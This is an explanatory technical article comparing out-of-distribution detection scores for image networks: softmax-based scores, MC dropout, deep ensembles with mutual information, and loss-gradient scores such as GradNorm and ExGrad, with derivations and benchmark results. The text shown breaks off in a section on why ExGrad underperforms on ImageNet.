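# Gradient-based uncertainty compared with softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles for out-of-distribution detection

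## What are the four scores, and how are they tested?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture shows something that is not on the list. A detector therefore gives each input a numerical score, and a threshold on the score separates in-distribution (ID) inputs, which resemble the training data, from OOD ones.

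At least four scores can measure how uncertain a neural network is about an input. Softmax entropy measures how widely a single prediction spreads its probability over the classes. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout makes many predictions with one network, randomly perturbed each time, while a deep ensemble makes several predictions with separately trained networks. Both methods compute a score by comparing or averaging their predictions. A gradient score measures the size of a training loss's gradient with respect to the network's weights.

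*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks. The network gave its top class a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a house number from another dataset, SVHN, even though none of the ten classes fits a digit. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the probability was 1.0.

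The same problem arises at each pixel in semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Maag and Riedlinger, 2023) gives the example of a road scene in which a sloth crosses the street. A network trained only on German city traffic labelled parts of the sloth as vegetation, terrain and person. An OOD detector should mark the sloth's pixels but not the rest of the street.

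Researchers differ on what counts as unfamiliar. The sloth picture comes from the benchmark in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021). The benchmark counts an object as anomalous only if it fits none of the training classes, so a car in a new colour does not qualify. Maag and Riedlinger also want detectors to flag objects of a known class that look very different from the training examples. Image-classification experiments often define OOD data more crudely, by training on one dataset and treating a second as OOD.

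### Scores from a single prediction

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. With C classes and logits z₁ to z_C, the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest entry of p, and a low value marks an input as OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced it as a deliberately simple baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

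Softmax entropy uses the whole vector:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes have equal probability, so a high value marks an input as OOD. With three classes, the prediction p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.39 nats, while p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has 1.09 nats, just under the maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10.

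MSP and entropy usually change together, but not always. For example, the vectors (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have an MSP of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested the divergence of p from the uniform distribution, which is closely related to entropy, and found that its detection results were highly correlated with those of MSP.

The energy score skips the softmax and works on the logits directly:

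energy score = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A high value indicates that an input is ID. Readers often confuse the sign. Liu and colleagues define energy with a minus sign in front, so high energy indicates OOD, and they then threshold the negative energy. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats higher energy as evidence of OOD.

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give identical probabilities, but their energy scores are 2.41 and 12.41. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. The largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher on ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels some of the signal. In their house-number example, the CIFAR-10 picture and the house number had nearly the same softmax value,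 but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

They also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs, because ordinary training lowers the energy (in their sign convention) of ID data. But the usual cross-entropy loss does not change when every logit of an input shifts by the same amount, so the loss alone does not determine the energy. Whether energy tracks density in a given network therefore has to be tested.

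### Why a softmax can be confident far from the training data

Softmax rarely gives a near-uniform prediction, even for meaningless inputs, partly because it exponentiates the logits. Small additions to the logits therefore produce large changes in the output. To reach p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the winning logit needs a lead of only 2.9 over the other two, and doubling all three logits raises the top probability from 0.9 to 0.994. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%.

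In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the stronger result that, for almost any input x, a ReLU network's softmax probability for one class tends to 1 as x is scaled up to αx with growing α. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) inside each. Once α is large enough, αx stays inside one region. There every logit changes in proportion to α, so the gaps between logits grow without limit, which drives the softmax probability of one class to 1. The theorem needs only the mild condition on the weights that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region.

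Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, since pixel values are bounded and a real image can't be scaled up forever. It does show that nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall with distance from the training data. The energy score does not automatically avoid this problem. If the winning logit grows along the ray, the energy score grows with it, and a high score marks an input as ID.

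In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) instead attribute the problem to using one fixed setting of the weights. Many different functions fit the training data about equally well but diverge far from it. A trained network represents only one of these functions, so its softmax output doesn't reflect the others. In their sketch of a two-class problem, the single fitted function gives a point far from the training data a probability of 1, while passing the whole range of plausible functions through the softmax gives a far less certain answer.

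### Scores from several predictions

This reasoning depends on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real ambiguity in the data, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates the first with repeated ruler measurements of a table, which always stay noisy, and the second with a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which improves when more cats are added. OOD detection needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Softmax entropy mixes the two kinds, so a blurred photograph halfway between two classes the model knows well can score as high as an object from no known class.

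MC dropout estimates the model's share of the uncertainty by perturbing one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step to curb over-fitting. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and send the same test input through the trained network T times, dropping a new random set of units each time. The average of the T softmax outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the measure of uncertainty. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*, used 20 passes; Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, used 30. The method doesn't change the trained network, although a network trained without dropout would need retraining for the method to make sense as Bayesian inference.

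In the Bayesian interpretation, random dropping amounts to sampling weights from an approximation to their posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, object that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, but users often pick the dropout rate by hand. They find it more plausible to interpret dropout as an average over many networks that share weights.

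A deep ensemble trains M separate networks of the same design, each with its own random starting weights and random data order. At test time, every network processes the input once, and the prediction is the unweighted average of the M probability vectors. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend M = 5 as a default. They train each network on the full training set. When they tried giving each one a random resample instead (bagging), which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, performance got worse. They chose ensembles because Bayesian neural networks are often harder to implement and slower to train, while an ensemble needs few changes to ordinary training and runs in parallel.

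Both procedures leave a set of probability vectors p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᵀ⁾ with average p̄ (for an ensemble, T is simply M). Mutual information reduces the set to one number:

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(p⁽ᵗ⁾)

The ensemble score is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. A high value marks an input as out-of-distribution (OOD).

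| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members disagree | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Both undecided | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is the same in both rows, so any score computed only from the average is also the same. Mutual information is about 0.37 nats when two confident members disagree, and zero when both give the same uncertain prediction. Maganti gives this as a reason to prefer mutual information to raw variance, which is harder to separate from a mean prediction near 0.5 when the output has two classes.

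The formula came into machine learning through a different problem, choosing which examples to label next. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted inputs on which the model as a whole is uncertain but its individual parameter settings make confident, conflicting predictions. They point out that picking inputs by entropy alone can lead a learner to query noisy or borderline cases repeatedly. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) describes this disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. It is only a proxy because five networks with the same design and the same data can all be wrong in the same way, and then their mutual information is low.

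In an informal note, Andreas (2021) describes a possible problem with mutual information. One ideal is for a classifier to make a uniform prediction on any OOD input. If every member of an ensemble did this, the members would agree perfectly, and mutual information would be zero on exactly the inputs it should flag, as in the second row of the table. The entropy of the averaged prediction would still be high, so it could flag them. Andreas offers this as a hypothesis rather than a finding, but the arithmetic is sound, and it means the best way to score an ensemble depends partly on how its members behave on OOD inputs.

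"MC dropout" and "deep ensemble" name ways of producing predictions, so a comparison still has to specify the score. Maganti uses mutual information, while DeVries and Taylor use the entropy of the averaged softmax. Two papers can therefore both list an MC dropout baseline but report different quantities.

### Loss gradients

Training a network involves computing a loss, which measures how far a prediction lies from the correct label, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each weight. Maag and Riedlinger observe that once training has settled, these gradients cancel out on average over the training distribution. A good network should then produce only small gradients on familiar inputs, and plausibly larger ones on unfamiliar inputs, so their method treats a large gradient as a sign of OOD. This reasoning motivates the method but doesn't prove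 that it works, since gradients can cancel out on average without each being small. The method also needs a stand-in for the correct label, which is unavailable at test time, and the choice of stand-in matters a lot. Its advantages are that a gradient reflects the network's internal features as well as its output, and that it needs neither repeated sampling nor extra networks.

### How researchers test a detector

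To test a score, researchers compute it on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs and check how well it separates the two groups. They treat one group as the positive class. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of positives that the detector labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it labels positive. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive input scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Because AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, a score can be useless as a measure of confidence but still work decently as a detector. For example, the digit classifier that assigned 91% confidence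 to random noise still reached an AUROC of 90% against that noise with MSP, because real digits mostly scored higher.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positives, so a lower value is better.

AuPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged items that are positive. Unlike the true and false positive rates, precision depends on how common positives are. A random detector's AuPRC roughly equals the share of positives in the data.

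Segmentation papers rely on AuPRC because of that dependence. In an example image of one million pixels, 1,000 pixels (0.1%) belong to an unknown object and form the positive class. The table compares two imaginary detectors, assuming that scores follow bell curves of the same width on normal and anomalous pixels.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| FPR95 | 5% | 1% |
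| False alarms alongside 950 correct detections | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Precision at that threshold | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| AuPRC | about 0.50 | about 0.76 |

Both detectors look close to perfect by AUROC, with scores less than one point apart. But at the 95% threshold, detector A raises more than fifty false alarms for every correct detection, while detector B raises about ten. AuPRC reflects this difference because precision depends directly on the number of normal pixels, which is very large.

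Real benchmarks come close to these proportions. In RoadObstacle21, a dataset from Chan and colleagues, obstacles cover 0.12% of all pixels. Their evaluation ignores everything outside the road, which raises the share to about 0.3% of evaluated pixels. That share is about 0.8% in their filtered version of the LostAndFound test set and about 14% in RoadAnomaly21. An AuPRC of 15% would therefore be close to guessing on RoadAnomaly21 but about fifty times better than guessing on RoadObstacle21, so raw values are not comparable across datasets. Large objects also dominate AuPRC when it is computed over pixels, so Chan and colleagues add measures that count whole objects.

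Papers also differ on which class they treat as positive, and this choice can change the AuPRC substantially. Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, while Chan and colleagues treat anomalies as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel report AuPRC both ways. In one of their text experiments, they trained a classifier on six news subjects and tested it on data in which 4.5% of the articles covered two other subjects. The same scores gave an AuPRC of 100%, after rounding, with ID as the positive class and 56% with OOD as the positive class. AUROC was 92% either way, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

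The meaning of FPR95 also depends on which class is positive. If ID is positive, an FPR95 of 30% means that the detector accepts 30% of OOD inputs as ID when it correctly accepts 95% of ID inputs. If OOD is positive, it means that the detector flags 30% of ID inputs as OOD when it correctly flags 95% of OOD inputs.

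## How does a gradient become an uncertainty score?

A loss gradient has one entry for every weight in the network, often millions of them, and computing it requires a label. Reducing it to one number that a threshold can act on takes four choices:

- The auxiliary label, which stands in for the unknown true label. It can be the class the network predicts, a uniform label that gives every class a weight of 1/C, or a label drawn at random from the softmax output p.
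- The layer or layers whose weights enter the gradient.
- The norm that measures the gradient's size. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, so large entries count for more.
- The order of operations when there are several labels. One can average the gradients and take the norm of the result, or take a norm for each label and average the norms.

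In an early version, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018, *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*) used the predicted class as the label to compute the gradient. A large gradient means the network would need major re-learning even if its prediction were true. They call this "re-learning-stress" and interpret it as uncertainty. They recorded several summaries of the gradient, including its L1 and L2 norms, smallest and largest entries, and skewness, both for single layers and for the whole network.

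Computing a separate gradient for every possible class is slow when there are many classes. To avoid this, *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) introduces "confounding" labels, which mark several classes as present, or none, and so differ from every training label. Its experiments use the label that marks all classes as present.

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, the L1 norm of the last layer's gradient, computed with a uniform label. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proposed ExGrad, which draws labels from the network's prediction and averages the gradient norms.

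### The last-layer gradient

At the last layer, these scores reduce to short formulas. The layer receives a feature vector h with m entries and computes each logit as

zⱼ = Σᵢ hᵢWᵢⱼ + bⱼ

where W holds the weights and b the biases. Let y be a label vector whose entries sum to 1, such as a one-hot label (1 for one class and 0 for the rest) or the uniform label. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ

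The definition of softmax gives log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Substituting this, and using the fact that the entries of y sum to 1, gives

L = −Σₖ yₖzₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to one logit zⱼ, the first term contributes −yⱼ. The second contributes exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is pⱼ. Hence

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

The weight Wᵢⱼ affects only logit j, and raising it by one unit raises that logit by hᵢ. The chain rule then gives

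∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = hᵢ(pⱼ − yⱼ)

The full gradient is therefore an m-by-C grid of numbers, the outer product of h and p − y. Because each entry is a product of one feature and one output difference, the L1 norm splits into two factors:

Σᵢ Σⱼ |hᵢ| |pⱼ − yⱼ| = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) × (Σⱼ |pⱼ − yⱼ|)

The same works for a norm of any order q:

‖∂L/∂W‖_q = ‖h‖_q × ‖p − y‖_q

The left factor is the feature norm and the right one is the output term. An ordinary forward pass already produces both h and p, so the score requires no backpropagation. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the gradient has about two million entries, but its norm depends on only 3,048 numbers. Two inputs with the same softmax output and the same feature norm get the same last-layer score, however different their features are.

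The gradient doesn't factorise as neatly in earlier layers, where it is the same vector p − y multiplied by a matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each weight in the layer. That matrix could hold extra information about the input, but the gradient still depends on the label only through p − y, and it is zero in every layer if the prediction equals the label.

Huang and colleagues compared gradients from different layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using four other image datasets as OOD data. The last layer's gradient, which is the simplest to compute, worked best. Its average FPR95, with ID as the positive class, was 54.7%, compared with 69.4% for all layers together and 73.5% for the first block of layers.

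### The formulas of GradNorm and ExGrad

Huang and colleagues define GradNorm through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the uniform distribution with p. This divergence differs from the cross-entropy loss with a uniform label only by a constant, so the gradients are identical. Setting yⱼ = 1/C in the result above gives

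GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ × Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/C|

In the original notation, the same score is U × V / C, where U = ‖h‖₁ and V = Σⱼ |1 − Cpⱼ|. Both versions assume a softmax without the temperature parameter that some detectors use to flatten or sharpen it. Igoe and colleagues point out that the output term is twice the total variation distance between p and the uniform distribution. This term is zero for a uniform prediction and largest when one class has all the probability. A high GradNorm score marks an input as ID.

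For ExGrad, take each class k in turn as a one-hot label. In p − y, the entry for class k has absolute value 1 − pₖ. The other entries are the remaining probabilities, which also add up to 1 − pₖ. The L1 norm of the last-layer gradient for label k is therefore 2(1 − pₖ)‖h‖₁. Weighting each label by its predicted probability gives

ExGrad = 2‖h‖₁ × Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Each term pₖ(1 − pₖ) is the variance of a yes-or-no variable that equals "yes" with probability pₖ. The sum of these terms is zero when the prediction is certain and largest when the prediction is uniform, so the output term behaves like softmax entropy.

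Researchers interpret that variance differently. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) also uses p(1 − p), but to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. It estimates epistemic uncertainty using the squared norm of the gradient of the output probability, rather than the gradient of a loss. Under this interpretation, ExGrad's output term would measure aleatoric uncertainty, which is less useful for OOD detection than epistemic uncertainty.

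ExGrad has to take the gradient norms before averaging. If labels are drawn from p, the average label is p, so the average of p − y is exactly zero for every input, and so is the average gradient in every layer. Igoe and colleagues nevertheless tested the norm of this average gradient and report a mean AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74, which presumably reflects rounding error or an implementation detail.

The order of averaging and taking the norm also matters when labels are drawn uniformly. Averaging the gradients' L1 norms over all C one-hot labels gives 2(1 − 1/C)‖h‖₁, which depends on the feature norm but not on the softmax output. GradNorm avoids this by averaging the gradients before taking the norm.

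The choice of norm has a less obvious effect. For ExGrad, replacing the L1 norm with the squared L2 norm leaves the output term unchanged, apart from the factor of 2, and only the feature norm changes:

Σₖ pₖ‖p − y⁽ᵏ⁾‖₂² = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

where y⁽ᵏ⁾ is the one-hot label for class k. For GradNorm, both factors change. Huang and colleagues found L1 the most effective norm, with an FPR95 up to 22 points lower than with L2. They suggest that L1 uses all entries of the gradient equally, while higher-order norms depend mostly on the largest. Their comparison can't show whether the benefit comes from the features or the output, because changing the norm of the whole gradient changes both.

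In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Wang and Ji (2024) argue that the most probable class dominates the ExGrad score. They instead weight each class by the square root of its probability, which raises the weight of a class with 5% probability from 0.05 to 0.22. They also use squared L2 norms and put more emphasis on layers closer to the output.

### Why a large gradient can mark either kind of input

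Researchers have given opposite accounts of which inputs should have large gradients. Lee and AlRegib start from training, where a large gradient changes the weights a lot. They imagine a classifier of dogs and horses that has to fit the label "car". For a picture of a dog, the network already has suitable features and only needs to connect them to the new label, but for an unfamiliar picture it must also learn new features, so the gradient should be larger. In a demonstration with a network trained on handwritten digits, the gradients were much smaller for digits than for images from four other datasets, while the loss values for digits and the other images overlapped.

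Huang and colleagues instead expect the gradient to be smaller on OOD inputs. A network usually makes a confident prediction on an ID input, and moving that prediction to a uniform one would require a large change. On an OOD input, the prediction is already closer to uniform, so the change should be smaller. This argument depends on OOD predictions being less confident on average, as do MSP and softmax entropy.

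The last-layer formula resolves most of the conflict. The output term is the distance between the prediction and the chosen label, and a typical prediction lies between the two labels. For example, two inputs with the same feature norm might give a confident prediction, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and an unsure one, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). With the predicted class as the label, y is (1, 0, 0) for both. The differences p − y are (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) and (−0.6, 0.3, 0.3), with absolute values summing to 0.2 and 1.2. With the uniform label, the sums are 1.13 and 0.13.

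| Auxiliary label | Output term (L1) | Confident prediction | Unsure prediction | High value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 2(1 − MSP) | 0.20 | 1.20 | OOD |
| Uniform (GradNorm) | Σⱼ \|pⱼ − 1/C\| | 1.13 | 0.13 | ID |
| Drawn from p (ExGrad) | 2Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) | 0.37 | 1.32 | OOD |

Huang and colleagues observed both patterns in the same network. ID images had larger gradients than OOD images with a uniform label and smaller ones with the predicted class, although the two groups overlapped heavily in the second case. Reversing the sign of the predicted-class score makes the directions agree, but the uniform label still performed better on SUN, a dataset of scene photographs, where its FPR95 was 48 percentage points lower.

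The feature norm helps explain the difference. In their network, it tended to be larger on ID images. This strengthens GradNorm, because both of its factors are then larger for ID inputs, but weakens the predicted-class score and ExGrad, because their output terms are larger for OOD inputs. In the example above, suppose the confident input is ID and has twice the feature norm of the unsure one. GradNorm's ratio between the two inputs doubles from 8.5 to 17, while the predicted-class ratio halves from 6 to 3. If the confident input's feature norm were more than six times as large, the predicted-class score would rank the pair in the wrong order.

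The score in the predicted-class row is closely related to the plain softmax baseline, since it equals (1 − MSP) times twice the feature norm. Oberdiek and colleagues trained a small network on digits, tested it on handwritten letters, and found an AUROC of 87.3% for the gradient's L2 norm and 87.6% for MSP.

*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) gives a related result for estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. It uses predicted labels and proves that the gradient norm is at most the size of the inputs, weighted by a factor between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the model predicts them. Here too, inputs that the model fits badly should have large gradients.

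Lee and AlRegib's method doesn't fit any row of the table. They specify a binary cross-entropy loss, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question, and a label of all ones, which does not sum to 1. Igoe and colleagues instead describe the loss as cross-entropy with a uniform label, which would make it the same as GradNorm's, even though the two methods make opposite predictions about whether unfamiliar images have larger or smaller gradients. If each logit passes through its own sigmoid function σ, as is usual with binary cross-entropy, the derivative for logit j is proportional to σ(zⱼ) − 1. Its size depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Lee and AlRegib also collect gradients from every layer, so their observation that unfamiliar images have larger gradients does not contradict GradNorm's result at the last layer.

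Even a fixed score can reverse direction from one network to another. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) applied GradNorm to two networks trained on the house numbers in SVHN. Against six OOD datasets, its AUROC was 97% to 98% on a ResNet but 38% to 42% on a DenseNet. OOD images therefore usually scored higher than ID ones on the DenseNet, the opposite of what GradNorm assumes. Either more confident predictions or larger feature norms on the OOD images could have caused this reversal. It would be wise to check the direction before deploying GradNorm on a new network.

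Papers also use the name GradNorm inconsistently. *DAVIS* (2026) and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) both describe it as Huang and colleagues do, with high values for ID inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the name for a largely different score, the L2 norm of the gradient with respect to the input, with the predicted class as the label and high values for OOD inputs. In segmentation, Maag and Riedlinger treat high values as a sign of OOD inputs for both the predicted-class and the uniform label, but their formula for the uniform label differs from the one derived here.

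### Detectors that use gradients in other ways

ODIN, an older OOD detector, also computes gradients at test time but doesn't use their size as a score. As Huang and colleagues explain, it differentiates with respect to the image's pixels rather than the weights. It then changes the image slightly to make the network more confident in its predicted class, runs the altered image through the network and scores the new softmax output. The method works because this change tends to widen the gap between the softmax scores of ID and OOD images.

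Lee and AlRegib instead train a second network on the gradients. For each set of weights or biases in the classifier, they compute the squared L2 norm of the gradient, and they join these norms into one vector per image. The second network, a small two-layer detector, learns to separate the vectors of ID images from those of OOD images. It can use patterns across layers, and no one has to decide in advance whether large gradients mean ID or OOD.

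However, such a detector needs OOD examples to learn from. For each pair of datasets, Lee and AlRegib used 40% of the gradient vectors for training, 40% for validation and 20% for testing, so their detector trained on images from the same OOD dataset it was tested on. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, it reached an AUROC of 99.8%, compared with 88.3% for MSP, which uses no OOD examples. Huang and colleagues call this setup unfair for that reason. When they retrained the detector with random noise in place of real OOD images, its FPR95 was 15 points worse than GradNorm's.

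Training a detector also makes the choice of label less important. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Lee and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC against SVHN of 99.9% with the all-ones label and 99.8% with the predicted class. Against images from ImageNet, it reached 96.9% and 95.1%. The largest of the three gaps, 74.9% to 71.0%, was on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. These gaps are small compared with the 48-point difference in FPR95 between labels that Huang and colleagues found when they used the norm directly, though the two studies used different networks, datasets and measures.

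Oberdiek and colleagues tested how much the OOD examples matter. Their detectors received the softmax entropy and all the gradient summaries, and were trained to separate correctly classified digits from everything else. They first trained a small neural network on digits alone, with the classifier's mistakes as the negative examples. Across five kinds of unfamiliar image, including letters, photographs and noise, it reached an AUROC of 80.6%, far below the 96.0% of entropy alone. Adding 200 images of random noise to the training data raised the AUROC to 95.5%. Adding another 200 photographs and 200 characters from other alphabets raised it to 96.6%, although the training data then included three of the five test categories.

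A simpler detector performed better when trained without OOD examples. Oberdiek and colleagues trained a regularised logistic regression on digits alone, and it distinguished digits from handwritten letters with an AUROC of 89.3%, slightly above the 88.4% for entropy.

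## Do gradients tell a classifier more than its softmax output does?

GradNorm beat the softmax baselines by a wide margin on the benchmark in the paper that introduced it. Huang and colleagues computed every score on the same network, a ResNetv2-101 from Google's Big Transfer (BiT) family, trained on ImageNet alone. The OOD images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures, and shared no classes with ImageNet. The table gives averages over the four OOD datasets in percent, with ID as the positive class.

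| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| ODIN | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| Energy | 71.0 | 82.7 |
| GradNorm's feature norm alone | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| GradNorm's output term alone | 73.2 | 81.7 |
| GradNorm | 54.7 | 86.3 |

GradNorm accepts 55% of OOD images as ID, which is still a lot, but less than the 71% that the energy score accepts. Its AUROC is 3.6 points higher than energy's, a more modest gain. Neither of GradNorm's two factors does as well alone as their product, so they must make partly different mistakes.

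The temperature experiments confirm this split. Dividing the logits by a very small temperature puts nearly all of each image's softmax probability on one class. The output term is then nearly the same for all images, so only the feature norm distinguishes them. At a temperature of 0.0625, GradNorm's FPR95 was 71.0% and its AUROC was 74.7%, the same as for the feature norm alone.

GradNorm also had a lower average FPR95 than energy on other networks. On a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, it averaged 41.0% against energy's 51.3%, although their AUROCs were within a point of each other. On a small ResNet-20, it averaged 28.4% against 39.7% with CIFAR-10 as ID, and 56.1% against 70.6% with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With both ID datasets, however, energy did better on scene photographs from Places365 (46.5% against GradNorm's 57.9% for CIFAR-10, and 82.6% against 88.7% for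 CIFAR-100).

GradNorm tended to do worse on larger models. Of five BiT networks, a 101-layer ResNet of standard width did best, with an FPR95 of 55.8%. The smallest network, with 50 layers, was close behind at 56.9%. Tripling the width of the 101-layer network raised its FPR95 to 66.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest that over-parameterisation makes the gradients of ID and OOD images harder to distinguish.

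"On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild" reports that GradNorm detected out-of-distribution inputs much better than the KL divergence whose gradient it uses, and presents this as an advantage of gradients over outputs. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the divergence depends only on the softmax output, while GradNorm also includes the feature norm. The extra information could therefore come from the features.

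The other finding is that the last layer's gradient works better than the whole network's. AUROC is 86.3% for the last layer, 85.1% for the block of layers before it and 81.1% for all layers together, and the gap is larger in FPR95. An L1 norm over all layers sums millions of entries, and the layers with the largest totals dominate. Earlier layers could contain useful information that this sum obscures.

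### The same scores without gradients

Igoe and colleagues tested whether the gradients themselves contribute anything to OOD detection. They tested publicly available classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN and CIFAR-10, each against images from the other two datasets. This gave six ID–OOD pairs, with 10,000 test images from each dataset. They also repeated Huang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment with the same type of network. The table shows average AUROC in percent.

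| Score | Six small pairs | ImageNet, four OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| Energy | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| GradNorm's output term | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| ExGrad's output term | 93.3 | 79.9 |
| Feature norm × MSP | 91.3 | 82.1 |
| Feature norm × energy | 89.6 | 87.9 |
| GradNorm | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| ExGrad | 92.5 | 69.4 |

On the small pairs, the two output terms did better on average than the gradient scores they came from. The margins were small compared with the variation between pairs, and MSP did about as well as either output term. These results suggest that gradients brought no average benefit on these pairs.

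Gradients did help on one pair of datasets, with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. GradNorm's AUROC was 99.5%, against 94.8% for its output term alone. In the same experiment, a score that averages the L1 norms of the last-layer gradients over all possible labels also reached 99.5%. By the formula in the previous section, this score depends only on the feature norm, so the gain came from the size of the features, which was enough to separate these two datasets.

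The feature norm was much more useful on ImageNet. Multiplying MSP, energy and GradNorm's output term by the feature norm improved each of them on all four OOD datasets. The product of feature norm and energy also beat GradNorm on all four, although its definition has no gradient. Igoe and colleagues conclude that GradNorm works well because it combines features with outputs. They suggest that overconfident softmax outputs are less of a problem in small models, which would explain why the output alone was enough there.

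They also tried 12 orders of norm for measuring the size of the features, each with four output terms. The best of the 48 combinations, the L0.3 norm times energy, reached 91.7% on ImageNet, higher than the 90.1% of MOS, a detector that requires special training. But they chose that combination on the same test sets that produced the result, which they acknowledge isn't entirely fair. The 87.9% for the ordinary L1 norm is a safer estimate.

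### Why ExGrad fails on ImageNet

ExGrad's AUROC on ImageNet was 10 points below that of its output term alone. The conflict between its two factors, described in the previous section, can cause this gap. The output term, Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), tends to be larger for OOD images, while the feature norm tends to be larger for ID images. Their product therefore ranks an ID and an OOD image correctly only if the ratio of their output terms (OOD to ID) exceeds the ratio of their feature norms (ID to OOD).

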